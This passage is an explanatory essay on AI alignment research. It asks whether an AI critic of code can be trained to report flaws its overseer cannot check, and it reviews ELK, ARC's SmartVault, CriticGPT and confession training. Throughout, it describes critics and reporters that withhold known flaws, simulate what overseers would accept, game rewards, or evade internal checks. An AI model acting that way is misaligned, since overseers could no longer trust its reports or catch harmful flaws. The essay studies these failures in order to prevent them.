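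Critique B began as knowledge of this sort, drawn from the patch's resemblance to programs that had failed. If the critic can turn that impression into a simulation or a few traffic figures, debate or amplification may enable the overseer to recognize the flaw. If it can't, the critic has no faulty step to point to. It could show the overseer some of the programs that failed, but the overseer would need experience it lacks to judge whether the patch resembles them in the way that matters.

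The critic might construct a different argument for the same conclusion. Barnes and Christiano note that even an honest debater may have to do this, because its real reasons rest on intuitions the judge doesn't share. But the new argument may be long and fragile, and the critic's intuition may not help it find mistakes in an argument so unlike its own reasoning.

Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments short or robust enough for debate to verify. They see two ways to supervise models that make such decisions. Researchers could look for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find the errors, or find grounds for trusting what a model has learned from data without checking each conclusion through debate.

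## Whether the critic's problem is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge

A model's latent knowledge is what its internal computation represents about the world, whether or not its outputs mention it. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report that knowledge when the overseer can't check the report. Researchers work on ELK to find grounds for trusting what a model has learned without checking each of its conclusions. A critic that foresees the failure in Critique B but leaves it out has latent knowledge. Getting the critic to report that failure is nearly the same problem as ELK, but the usual way of rewarding critics makes it harder.

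### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a hypothetical building called the SmartVault, where an AI system guards a diamond by controlling doors, traps and other devices. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and the system searches for actions whose predicted videos they would like.

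This lets people judge plans that are too complicated for them to follow, but only by what the camera shows. Under some plans, a thief might put a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond still in place, and then take the diamond. The predicted video would show nothing wrong, but the predictor could hardly have predicted it correctly without representing the screen somewhere in its computation.

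More cameras would help, just as better tools help a critic's overseer. Christiano and colleagues recommend installing them but don't want to depend on them, because people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it. They would rather ask the system what happened, so they add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

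Training the reporter requires questions whose answers people already know. The simplest approach is to let a weak AI operate the vault, so that people can follow everything it does, including clumsy attempts to tamper with the camera. The reporter learns to answer questions about these cases, and its developers hope it will keep answering truthfully when a stronger AI does things that people can't follow.

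### Two reporters with the same score

Two different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator bases its answers on the predictor's internal model of the world. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's position and converts it into terms people use, such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country". The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from only the actions and the predicted video, and gives that as its answer.

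When people can tell what happened, the two reporters agree. When a thief fakes the camera image perfectly, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe. The training data contain no such cases, so both reporters earn the same score. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* compares this to a robot rewarded for putting strawberries in a metal bucket. If strawberries are the only red things nearby and the bucket is the brightest thing in view, a robot that learns to put red things in the brightest place earns the same reward as one that learns the intended task.

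Training then produces whichever reporter the algorithm finds more easily. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that this would be the direct translator, because the predictor already represents what happened and the reporter only needs to put it into words. But they also describe possible predictors that represent the world so differently from us that simulating a person would be simpler than translating.

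### The critic as a reporter

The parts of the SmartVault correspond closely to the payment patch and its critic.

| SmartVault | Payment patch |
|---|---|
| The predictor's computation, which registers the screen in front of the camera | The critic's computation, which registers the coming failure |
| The reporter's answers | The critic's written critiques |
| The actions and the video | The code and the results of any tests |
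| Direct translator | A critic that reports every flaw it knows about |
| Human simulator | A critic that reports whatever the overseer would accept |

The match in the last row is slightly inexact. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video, whereas a critic rewarded for accepted critiques must predict what the overseer will conclude after reading the critique. Such a critic could report a security vulnerability that nobody had noticed, as long as an expert could confirm it from the description. Because it simulates a person with good advice about where to look, it is much more useful than a simulator of an unaided person, but its reward gives it no more incentive to tell the truth about the fragile and sturdy patches.

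A discriminator is also a kind of reporter. Saunders and colleagues trained theirs on people's judgements, so it could be a human simulator and, like the critic, fail to report flaws that people can't confirm.

### From a solution to ELK to an honest critic

If someone found a training method that solved ELK, developers could apply it to the critic and ask whether it knows of a flaw in the patch. If the critic said yes, they could ask what would go wrong and when. The overseer wouldn't have to confirm the answers, because the training method would be the reason to believe them. If developers asked whether payments will stop on the busiest day, a plain "yes" would be enough to hold the patch back.

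This step works only for the questions covered by narrow elicitation, to which Christiano and colleagues limit themselves. These are questions that people already understand and whose right answer would be clear to anyone who knew the facts. They include whether the service will stop taking payments, but not whether the patch is well designed. "Does it have a flaw?" falls in between, so a careful overseer would ask about particular outcomes, such as lost payments, double charges and leaked card numbers. Even an honest critic would then not help with a harmful outcome that nobody thought to ask about.

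Christiano and colleagues believe that narrow questions may still be enough to deploy even very powerful AI safely. They reason that if people can make sure they stay safe and have time to grow wiser, they can leave the harder questions to their future selves.

ELK also requires the model to have the relevant knowledge. The SmartVault's predictor must register tampering to predict the video well, whereas a critic can earn a high reward for accepted critiques without distinguishing fragile patches from sturdy ones. The critic may have learned the difference earlier, from reading large amounts of code, but it may lose that knowledge while being trained as a critic. Developers would therefore do better to apply the ELK method to whichever model has the most knowledge about the patch, which could be the answer model.

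### From an honest critic to a solution to ELK

The argument also works in reverse. Suppose developers had a critic that reported every flaw it knew about and could state. To find out whether the diamond is in the vault, they could ask it for flaws in the answer "The diamond is in the vault" and then in the answer "The diamond is not in the vault". If the critic objected only to the first, they would know the diamond was gone.

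This fits how Christiano and colleagues define success. They require that a model never give an answer when it unambiguously knows that another is better, and an honest critic shown the worse answer would point this out. The method also works for questions with more than two possible answers. If the diamond could be in the vault, in a robber's pack or abroad, the critic reviews three answers. If the overseer wants a number, it can ask yes-or-no questions that each halve the range, and 20 of them are enough to pick out one value from about a million.

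The flaw in the first answer is that the diamond isn't there. Anyone can understand that, even if the thief used undiscovered physics, so the critic doesn't have to explain how the theft worked.

However, the critic needs access to what the predictor knows. If it saw only the video and the list of actions, it would have to work out the theft for itself, so it must share the predictor's computation, as the reporter does. Its silence is informative only if it reports everything. If it objects to neither answer, the overseer should conclude that the critic doesn't know which is right. A critic that considers the diamond 60% likely to be safe has no clear objection to either answer, so the overseer would have to give it probabilities to criticise instead.

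Under these conditions, the ideal versions of the two problems are equivalent for narrow questions. Any reward guaranteed to produce a fully honest critic would also solve narrow ELK, so it would have to work in every counterexample that ELK researchers have found. A critic that reports most of what it knows, most of the time, can still be useful without that guarantee.

### Which flaws fall under ELK

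Uncheckable flaws, such as the one in Critique B, are the central case.

Getting a critic to report flaws the overseer missed doesn't require a solution to ELK, because the overseer can confirm those flaws and reward the critic for reporting them. They can still go unreported if the critic never tries the right critique. *Auditing LMs with counterfactual search* gives the example of a paper claiming that a type of language model can't learn to plan without writing out its reasoning. A capable model might know that the result would no longer hold after a small change to the code that gives the network the order of the words. Human reviewers wouldn't think of this change, and a critic that starts out imitating human reviews would almost never suggest it.

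The post treats this as part of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). But an overseer who read the critique could make the change, run the code and see the result, so the flaw counts as a missed flaw. The difficulty is finding the critique, which the overseer would have good reason to reward. The post therefore proposes searching for altered versions of the paper and code that change the model's verdict, in the hope that one of them will make the flaw visible to the overseer.

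Narrow ELK covers the consequences of an inexpressible flaw, but not the flaw itself, because it doesn't require a model to teach people new concepts. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that knows about viruses, questioned by people who think that miasma (bad air) causes flu. The AI doesn't have to explain viruses to them, but if someone had poisoned the guests at a party, it would be plainly wrong for the AI to blame miasma. Similarly, a critic might have no words for what is wrong with a patch and still be able to say truthfully that payments will stop.

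ELK does not cover flaws that the predictor doesn't know about. The direct translator reports the predictor's beliefs, so whenever the predictor is wrong, the direct translator is wrong too.

### Training on the overseer's mistakes

The SmartVault's reporter trains only on cases where people are confident of the answer. Developers usually reward a critic on every answer it reviews, including answers whose flaws the overseer can't confirm, so the two kinds of critic no longer earn equal reward.

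Under the invented rewards used earlier for the payment patch, the honest critic and the simulator earn the same over 20 flaws that the overseer can confirm, provided that the overseer's occasional mistakes are random. If one of the 20 resembles the flaw in Critique B, the simulator earns slightly more by leaving it out. It gains another 0.25 each time it makes a false claim as convincing as Critique C, and the honest critic would never make such a claim.

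Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that any systematic mistake in the labels favours the human simulator, because the simulator copies the mistake. They leave this problem to an appendix because they think developers have several promising ways to reduce mistakes, and because the human simulator could emerge even from perfect data. They note that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, put more weight on mistakes in the data. Their emphasis is reasonable for the SmartVault, but mistakes in the data are the first concern for a critic that trains on every verdict of a weak overseer.

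The labels may have to be extremely accurate. Christiano and colleagues consider a reporter that needs a billion examples and allow no mistakes among them, which requires an error rate of about one in a billion. If 10,000 examples were enough, any rate well below one in 10,000 would be low enough. The programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' study accepted about half of the incorrect assertions they saw. If the training algorithm tended to favour the honest reporter, it could tolerate more mistakes, but Christiano and colleagues say it is hard to predict how many.

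Developers could tie the critic's reward to accuracy again by rewarding it only in cases where the overseer is reliable. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising an answer only when a person is confident that some alternative is better. They also suggest training an AI critic to point out how the person's judgement might be wrong, which would make the critic one of the tools for eliciting latent knowledge.

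This second critic has an easier job than one that reviews patches, because it only has to raise a justified doubt. Suppose the overseer is about to approve both the fragile patch and the sturdy one, and the critic warns about heavy traffic each time. The overseer can't confirm either warning and becomes unsure about both patches. The developers drop both from the training data, so no mistake gets in. Losing some data is acceptable as long as enough clear cases remain.

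Christiano and colleagues expect a model that can predict both the truth and people's judgements to be good at this. They concede in a footnote that a sufficiently sophisticated AI might be able to make a person doubt anything, and they count on methods such as debate to prevent it. Today's overseers seem more likely to be too confident than too doubtful. Kaufman and colleagues' programmers were about as confident when judging incorrect assertions as when judging correct ones, and Recchia and colleagues' participants became more confident in wrong answers after 20 minutes of research. If overseers don't know when they are out of their depth, their confidence is not a reliable way to choose which cases to keep.

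Even a perfect filter would leave open how the critic generalises. The filtered data would contain no flaws like the one in Critique B, so the critic's response to such flaws would depend on what it had learned from other kinds. It might have learned to report what it believes or what the overseer would accept.

ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the worst case, in which people can see nothing in common between the tampering they can detect and the tampering they can't. A reporter's honesty about the detectable kind would then be little evidence of its honesty about the other. Software failures can be more alike than this. A service that collapses under heavy traffic resembles smaller failures that an overseer can reproduce on a laptop, and honesty may carry over more easily between similar cases. Some researchers try to make it more likely to carry over by penalising features they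 expect in a reporter that simulates a person, such as the extra computation the simulation needs.

### Three ways to get better labels

Christiano and colleagues also look for training data that would separate the two reporters. They work through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" describes a possible situation where the strategy would still produce a reporter that hides what it knows. The builder tries three ways to give the people who label the data more knowledge.

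A human operator controls the vault's devices, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, but an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing. A reporter that simulates the observer now gives a wrong answer, and training penalises it. McAleese and colleagues similarly had contractors insert bugs into programs, so each contractor knew that the bug was there.

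The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer who checks all hundred weaknesses. The reporter answers every training question correctly except when the operator's trick also fools the predictor, in which case the direct translator would be wrong too. But it still gives a false answer when a more capable AI exploits a fact about transistors that no person knows. A critic trained on inserted bugs might similarly report any bug a contractor could have thought of, but no others.

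**AI help with science.** Before people operate the vault, AI assistants help them run experiments, weigh arguments and learn more about the world. The people might then discover the fact about transistors, use it to fool the camera, and label the result correctly. Developers might train the assistants with debate or iterated amplification. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these methods work as well as anyone could hope, and so set aside obstacles such as obfuscated arguments.

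The breaker replies that people and their assistants may need more computation than the predictor did to gain the same knowledge. The predictor learned by gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors, while people and their assistants learn by forming and testing ideas that people can understand. Christiano and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a more powerful successor might take far less computation than training a model that could explain why a particular protein folds as it does. If the available computation runs out before the assistants have explained everything the predictor knows, a reporter can simulate the best-informed person that this computation can produce and still pass every test.

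This is why Christiano and colleagues say that debate and amplification would not solve ELK even if they worked. The assistants would honestly explain as much as they could, but the predictor would know more than they had the resources to explain. This differs from the objection that debaters may be unable to find the error in a long argument, which is about debate failing at its own task. An overseer helped by perfect debate could reward the critic for true reports of every flaw the debaters made clear, but could not tell true reports of other flaws from false ones.

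The size of that remainder is an open question. Christiano and colleagues claim only that the gap in required resources is plausible. They allow that someone might defeat the counterexample by showing that people can learn anything gradient descent can.

**Adopting the best model of the world.** In the third strategy, called imitative generalisation, people use gradient descent to improve their own understanding. It searches through changes they could make to their picture of the world and selects the one that would let them predict the videos best. They adopt the new picture, use it to operate the vault and label the results. If this works, they know as much as could be learned with the computation used for the predictor.

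The breaker points out that the description of the world that predicts best may not include diamonds or robbers. People would then have a set of rules that predicted every video, without knowing which quantities in the rules, if any, stood for the diamond. They would need someone to translate the rules into familiar terms, which is the problem they began with. Christiano and colleagues hope people could recognise the right translation once they found it, perhaps within a few years. They compare this to receiving the code of a simulation we live in, which would be much easier to understand than to discover. But they can't yet say how people would know a translation was correct.

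In each round, the breaker answers by having the reporter simulate whoever now supplies the labels, or by taking away the familiar terms in which that person could write them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls the general version of this move "get what you train for", because the model chooses whatever output scores best. ARC suspects that better data alone can't solve ELK and that a solution must also take account of how the model works inside. In early 2022 it offered prizes for strategies that could survive the known counterexamples. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, according to its *ELK prize results*. Several proposals contained ideas new to the organisers, but most explored approaches they had already considered.

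### Whether a critic needs a worst-case solution

ARC rejects a strategy as soon as someone describes one situation in which it would fail, however unlikely. Christiano and colleagues use this standard because they can test many ideas on paper in the time one experiment takes. They also fear that a method that works for AI systems about as capable as people could fail soon after systems become more capable, before anyone has time to replace it.

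ARC also requires that training the honest model take only slightly more computation than training the same model without the safeguard, because otherwise developers would have an incentive to leave the safeguard out. The counterexample about AI assistants depends on this requirement, because ARC expects that people could eventually understand what the predictor knows if they had enough time or help. An organisation willing to spend ten times as much on reviewing its most important software could therefore check flaws that ARC's standard counts as out of reach.

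A developer who has to review payment patches can reasonably ask for less than the worst-case solution ARC wants. ARC says the situations in its counterexamples may or may not come up in practice, and Christiano put the chance that such a solution exists at perhaps 50%.

In the experience of Christiano and colleagues, people who are optimistic about alignment tend to expect one of two things. Some think that models trained to be honest about easy questions will also be honest about hard ones. Others think that ELK will become a serious problem only for systems far more capable than people, and that weaker systems, supervised with methods such as debate, can help solve it before then. Critics fit naturally into the second plan. They need to make only the harmful flaws that current systems produce checkable by the overseer, and to keep doing so as those systems improve.

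The overseer may not even have to reach a final verdict. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a weak model as a critic of a stronger one. The critic only has to suggest a direction for revision that isn't misleading, without solving the task or choosing the right answer, so that the stronger model makes better use of what it already knows. A comment such as "consider what happens when the bank is slow to reply" might lead a strong answer model to repair the payment patch, even if nobody has confirmed that the patch would fail. This method uses some of the stronger model's latent knowledge without making it visible, but it depends on the model applying that knowledge in good faith, which the overseer can't confirm.

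Elasky and colleagues add some practical support, finding that the mistakes that critics prevented were mostly acceptances of wrong answers. Such mistakes matter most if the verdicts serve as rewards, because rewarding a bad answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable. They recommend that developers check that a critic classifies answers better than the judge does, and that the judge verifies its claims, before relying on it for a new kind of task. Developers can do the first check only on answers whose correctness they can establish another way, so it provides little evidence about flaws that nobody can confirm.

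Whether the critic's problem is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge depends largely on whether people eventually see the flaw. If the payment patch fails, it will fail visibly on a busy day. The developers can then restore the old version, and over the years they can learn how often warnings like Critique B come true. In ARC's worst case, the thief has replaced everything the cameras see with a convincing simulation, and nothing people do afterwards reveals it. Automated safety research may be uncomfortably close to that case if the first clear sign of a mistake is the release of a dangerous system.

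The amount of searching matters too. Suppose one plan in a million contains a harmful flaw that the overseer can't check even with a critic's help. If people review 100 plans that an AI system proposed without selecting for how good they look, the chance that any of them has such a flaw is about one in 10,000. If the system searches through ten million plans for the one that looks best, about ten of them will have such a flaw. A plan that makes the screen always show the diamond in its place may well look better than an honest plan that leaves a small visible risk of theft, so the search could easily settle on one of those ten.

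## Ways to reward a critic beyond what the overseer can check

The argument that a critic inherits its overseer's blind spots applies only if the critic's reward depends entirely on what the overseer can observe. Developers can get around the overseer's limits by planting flaws and rewarding the critic for finding them, waiting to see how an answer turns out, training the critic under a better overseer than it will have in use, or looking for the critic's knowledge in its internal computation. These methods have all had some success in experiments. But they all need cases where somebody knows the truth, and the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is about what the critic does in other cases.

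### Planted flaws

Developers can reward a critic for finding a planted bug, even if a reviewer would struggle to confirm it. McAleese and colleagues produced most of CriticGPT's training data this way in 2024. Contractors edited subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The researchers asked the contractors to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this requirement, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find. Each contractor then ranked their own description of the bug alongside three critiques written by models.

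CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. By a rough estimate, an ordinary model would have needed 30 times as much computation in its initial training to match CriticGPT's catch rate.

The skill also carried over to answers without planted flaws. The researchers ran CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without critiques, the rating was similarly poor only 6% of the time. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first covers only answers in which CriticGPT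 had reported a problem. Contractors could also confirm all of these flaws after reading about them, so the flaws were still within what the overseer could check, even though the first contractor had missed them.

CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than human reviewers did, though less often than ChatGPT. Contractors who edited its critiques did so less often than CriticGPT but more often than reviewers working alone. Training by reward also made the critic more cautious. On naturally occurring bugs, its claims were more precise than ChatGPT's, but its critiques could be less complete. The researchers think a smaller training budget contributed to the incompleteness.

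To control the balance, they generated 28 candidate critiques of each program and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + *k* × number of passages criticised.

A larger *k* favours longer critiques. The researchers did not know which setting would be best for people rating answers.

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) makes planting bugs easier by using a program that changes a correct function in one place and keeps the result if it fails a hidden test. In a function that computes a term of an arithmetic progression, the program replaced *n* − 1 with *n* − 2. For a sequence that starts at 1 and rises by 2, the altered function gives 7 as the fifth term instead of 9.

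The drawback is that people can only plant flaws they can think of. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that their planted bugs differed from the mistakes models make naturally, and that they did not study bugs spread across many lines, which may be hard to locate or explain. Still, an engineer who has run payment systems could deliberately write patches that fail under heavy traffic, like the one in Critique B. A critic trained on these patches would be rewarded for warnings that an ordinary overseer could not confirm, because the engineer already knows what the flaws are.

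Beyond that point, ARC's counterexample about the human operator still applies. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert the bugs. This could produce flaws no person would have invented, but developers would need a way to check that the inserting model had described them correctly. Without one, they would have the same problem with that model as with the critic.

### Outcomes and tests

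The reward can also depend on what happens after the critique. The critic states a flaw, the answer model revises its answer, and a test or a known solution shows whether the revision is correct, so the overseer does not have to understand the critique.

Jin and colleagues, whose weak critics only suggest a direction for revision, use outcomes to select the critiques that a stronger model should learn from. A critique has to pass two checks. The strong model must give a correct answer after reading it, and the critique must be relevant and useful as guidance. The second check is there because a strong model can reach the right answer after reading a vague or irrelevant comment. The filter is

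*h* = *o* × *u*,

where *o* is 1 if the revised answer is correct, *u* is 1 if the critique is useful, and both are otherwise 0. The strong model then learns to answer without a critique as it would have answered with one. Jin and colleagues did not reward the critic for passing the filter, but developers could use *h* for that purpose.

Before any such training, critiques from a small model raised a larger model's accuracy at following detailed instructions from 61.6% to 72.1%, but raised its accuracy on very difficult science questions only from 50.5% to 52.0%. The researchers also took critiques that had led the larger model to abandon a right answer and reused them on its other attempts at the same question. With four attempts per question, the share of science questions it got right at least once fell from 74.8% without critiques to 68.2% with these.

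Training on the filtered critiques raised accuracy on instructions from 61.6% to 68.7%. With smaller models and a different set of science questions, accuracy rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six passes through the data, then fell to 39.3% after ten. The first check also requires the correct answers, which developers often don't have.

Even when the answers are available, a correct verdict can come with a wrong explanation. *Critique to Verify* had a model write critiques while looking at a reference solution, to make training examples for a verifier, a critic that judges whether mathematical solutions are correct. The researchers discarded every critique that ended in the wrong verdict, but when they read small samples of the rest, they judged only 77% to 80% of the critiques accurate.

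The same work shows that a reward based on known answers can easily go wrong. The verifier drifted towards calling every solution false in a run where about 75% of them were wrong, so that answer usually earned the reward. The researchers solved the problem by training on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so that giving the same answer every time is right only half the time.

The finished verifiers improved results modestly. Researchers sampled 16 answers to each problem. Weighting each answer's vote by the verifier's judgement, instead of taking a simple majority vote, raised accuracy from 55.7% to 58.2% for the smaller model and from 61.8% to 63.0% for the larger one. But balancing the data requires knowing which solutions are wrong, so developers can't balance a set of payment patches if they don't know which ones will fail.

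### Paying for proof of a flaw

Tests can prove that a program is wrong but not that it is right. Bottman and Oblomkov study how this affects a model that reviews programs. If the model labels a program "correct", it receives a reward *b* without any check. If it labels the program "buggy", it must supply an input meant to make the program fail, and it receives *r* if the program fails on that input and nothing otherwise.

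Suppose that the program is buggy and the model finds a working input with probability *p*. Saying "buggy" earns *pr* on average and saying "correct" always earns *b*, so honesty pays only if

*pr*/*b* > 1.

One of the code models found a working input in 73.5% of its attempts before this training. If the two rewards were equal, the ratio would be 0.735, and training would favour calling buggy programs correct.

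The experiments roughly agree with this rule. Before training, the two code models recognised 80% and 74% of correct programs. At a ratio of 0.95, both almost entirely stopped reporting bugs. At a ratio of 2, they kept reporting bugs and still recognised 79% and 78% of correct programs. At a ratio of 3, they reported even more bugs but recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs. False reports were never rewarded in this experiment, because no input makes a correct program fail the test. The models still made false reports because training them to call one program buggy also made them more likely to call others buggy.

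The influence runs the other way too. Correct programs reward the model for saying "correct", and this carries over to buggy ones. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore derive a stricter condition for the direction in which a training step moves the model:

*p̃r*/*b* > 1 + *κ*.

Here *p̃* is the success rate on programs where the model still gives both verdicts, and *κ* measures the pull from the correct programs. This pull is strong at first and weakens as the model settles on the right verdict for those programs. At a ratio of 1.25, the code models' bug reports fell nearly to zero before starting to recover.

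Rewarding proof can also teach the model to prove more. In a parallel task, the model decided whether a conclusion followed from a set of facts and rules. It needed no proof to answer that the conclusion followed, but to answer that it didn't, the model had to list everything that did. At a ratio of 0.95, the model became less honest at first in four runs, then recovered to between 68% and 85% honesty because its proofs had improved enough for honesty to earn more reward. In four comparison runs, proofs were rewarded at random, at the same average rate the model had earned at the start, and the model ended up giving false answers in all four.

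Developers may therefore do better to reward proof generously early in training and reduce that reward later. On a harder version of the logic task, three runs that followed this plan stayed at least 67% honest at a ratio of 0.92. Three runs that trained at that ratio from the start fell to between 4% and 15% honest, then recovered to between 20% and 47% by the end.

These results mean that a critic may be able to make some seemingly uncheckable flaws checkable if it learns from the reward to build a demonstration, such as a traffic simulation for Critique B. If it produced a working demonstration in one attempt in 100, the reward for proof would have to be more than 100 times the reward for silence. If it could never produce one, *p* would be zero and no reward would be high enough.

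### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Developers could instead wait for the shop's busiest day to see whether the patch fails. That day may come once a year, so the critic would get very few rewards for warnings like Critique B, and some would come only after the shop had lost payments. If the developers repaired the patch because of the warning, they would never learn whether the original would have failed. Few shops would agree to run some of the suspect patches unrepaired to find out.

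Outcome rewards avoid the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) when failures become visible and people can tolerate some of them. In the SmartVault example, the outcome people see is the camera image. Under a reward based on that image, a perfect fake would count as a success, and a critic that objected to it would be penalised for a false alarm.

### Training under a stronger overseer

Another approach is to train the critic where a good overseer is available and hope that its honesty carries over to work that no overseer can check. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) try to encourage this by describing in each training prompt how good the evaluator behind the feedback is. When people use the model after training, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any used in training.

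The experiment that most resembles criticism used one-digit addition. The model saw a sum with a user's answer and had to say whether the answer was correct. If the answer was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so and *s* for agreeing with the user, where *s* represented how suggestible the evaluator was. During training, *s* varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and the prompt stated its value. In the final test, the prompt described an evaluator with a suggestibility of 0%.

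| Training condition | Endorsed wrong sums (false-positive rate) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No description of the evaluator | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Descriptions shuffled at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The averages for correct descriptions combine two different outcomes. Harris and colleagues trained nine models in each condition, and six of the nine responded strongly to the description. The other three stayed about as willing to agree with users as the original model. The results also provide little evidence about overseers that are never reliable, because the model earned more for rejecting a wrong sum than for agreeing with it whenever *s* was below 1. Training thus rewarded the truth in half of the training range, and the prompt specified when it did.

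Their other experiment had no such cases. They trained a model on political articles written from four viewpoints, two progressive and two conservative, with the viewpoint stated in each prompt, and then asked it for "unbiased" writing. An AI judge rated 64.8% of the resulting pairs of answers even-handed, against 49.8% for a model trained on the same articles without the viewpoint labels. The original model, before this training, scored 82.0%, although it refused more requests. The labels undid part of the damage from biased training. Harris and colleagues treat the result as only indicative, partly because the judge was closely related to the model that wrote the articles.

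The original model already had some idea of what "unbiased" means, and the label let it use that idea. A critic might similarly understand what it means for an overseer to know everything about a patch. Developers could train the critic with some reviewers who had ten minutes and others who had an afternoon and a traffic simulator, describing each reviewer in the prompt. They could then ask the critic what it would tell a reviewer who knew exactly how the patch would behave.

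The Alignment Research Center considered this idea in 2022, when several entrants for its ELK prize proposed training a model on a series of evaluators, each of whom had more time or had done more research than the one before. They hoped the model would extrapolate to the truth. But it might instead learn to imitate an evaluator slightly better than the last in the series, who would still miss some kinds of tampering. If imitating that evaluator is easier than reporting the truth, nothing in the training favours the truth.

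Labelling the feedback with the evaluator's number can prevent this, because a model that always imitated *H*(*M*) would fail to reproduce the mistakes of earlier evaluators. However, the model might instead learn how the feedback varied with the label, and then treat a label that no real evaluator could have had as an error in the records. The critic could be unreliable for the same reason when given a description of an all-knowing reviewer. This method faces the ELK problem directly, because its success depends on which rule the critic learns from cases that fit more than one rule.

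### Rewarding models for admitting faults

Some developers reward honesty about faults separately from good work. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), OpenAI trained models to add a confession after their main answer and rewarded the confession for honesty, regardless of how well the model had done the task. The confessions rarely left out misbehaviour. The paper also describes work in which researchers trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. Those models also admitted to hidden objectives in adversarial tests, so some honesty carried over from faults that are easy to check to faults that are much harder to check.

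*Split Personality Training* separates honesty from the task further by putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers switch off while the model does its main work. Training the reporter therefore can't affect that work.

In all these cases, an evaluator still has to judge the confession during training. If the evaluator can't tell whether the model has confessed everything, a partial confession can get as much reward as a full one.

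In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) first taught a small language model to admit when it had failed to solve an arithmetic puzzle, in which it had to combine four numbers to reach a target. They then trained it 20 separate times, rewarding it only for solving puzzles, not for admitting failure. Across the 20 runs, the model ended up solving between 34% and 49% of the puzzles and admitting between 26% and 90% of its failures.

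The average changed little, from 68% before this training to 63% afterwards, and half of the runs ended above the starting point. Honesty rose or fell by chance rather than declining steadily, and even tiny differences in how the computer rounded numbers could affect the direction. In one test, the researchers copied a half-trained model and continued its training ten times, changing only the random choices in its later attempts. The resulting models admitted anywhere from 11% to 88% of their failures.

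The results were similar for the phrase "Thanks for the question". When nothing in training determined when to use it, its frequency ranged from 0% to 90% across runs. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use it, 19 of 20 runs followed the rule perfectly to the end. Feng and colleagues conclude that behaviours, regardless of their content, are especially likely to vary when training does not constrain them. Smaller tests with two other model families did not show the same large spread.

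This matters for a critic that has learned to be honest about checkable flaws. If its reward doesn't depend on what it reports about uncheckable flaws, its honesty about them might survive one training run and disappear in another, while its performance on checkable flaws looks the same in both. Developers who tested only one critic could draw the wrong conclusion about the training method. The researchers could measure the difference because the puzzles had checkable answers, but developers might not notice it for uncheckable flaws.

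Feng and colleagues reduced the variation by penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed attempts. The standard deviation of the admission rate fell from 0.189 to 0.089, but puzzle-solving got somewhat worse. With a larger model, false claims of success fell from 27% of failures to 14%, and failures the model did not mention fell from 21% to 2%. Such a penalty can preserve a critic's honesty only if the critic was honest to begin with.

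Rewarding admissions directly also worked in the code experiments, but only while the model still made some to reward. Developers who want a critic to report obscure flaws would therefore have to preserve the habit while the critic still has it.

### Penalising simulation of the overseer

The remaining methods involve looking inside the model. Several entrants for the ELK prize proposed training a reporter whose internal computation doesn't help predict what people will believe. A human simulator must contain something like a model of a person, so developers could train a second network to predict people's answers from the reporter's activations, including when people are too unsure for their answers to be used as training data. If the second network succeeded, the reporter would lose reward.

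The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a scrambled human simulator. Any reporter has a scrambled version that gives the same answers but whose parts are useless for any other task. Software developers scramble programs in a similar way to stop others from reusing their code. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating the predictor's knowledge, a scrambled simulator could still be simpler than an honest translator. It would pass the test, and training could select it. The proposal received an honourable mention but no prize.

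Penalizing a critic for modelling its overseer could also make its critiques worse. Even an honest critic needs to predict what the overseer will understand, because otherwise it can't explain a flaw in terms the overseer can use. Developers might avoid this by separating the part of the critic that decides whether a flaw exists from the part that explains it, and penalizing only the first.

A proposal that did win a prize uses the fact that small changes in the world should usually lead to small changes in an honest answer. Suppose a thief repeatedly raises a screen in front of the SmartVault's camera, taking a second the first time and half as long each time after that. People see the screen go up in the first nine attempts, but in the tenth it goes up between two frames and they notice nothing. An honest reporter says every time that the diamond is gone, while a human simulator says so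 nine times and then reports that it is safe. Developers could penalise such sudden changes.

For the payment patch, developers could gradually increase the traffic until it exceeded what the test system could handle. It would be suspicious if the critic warned of problems just below that limit but not just above it.

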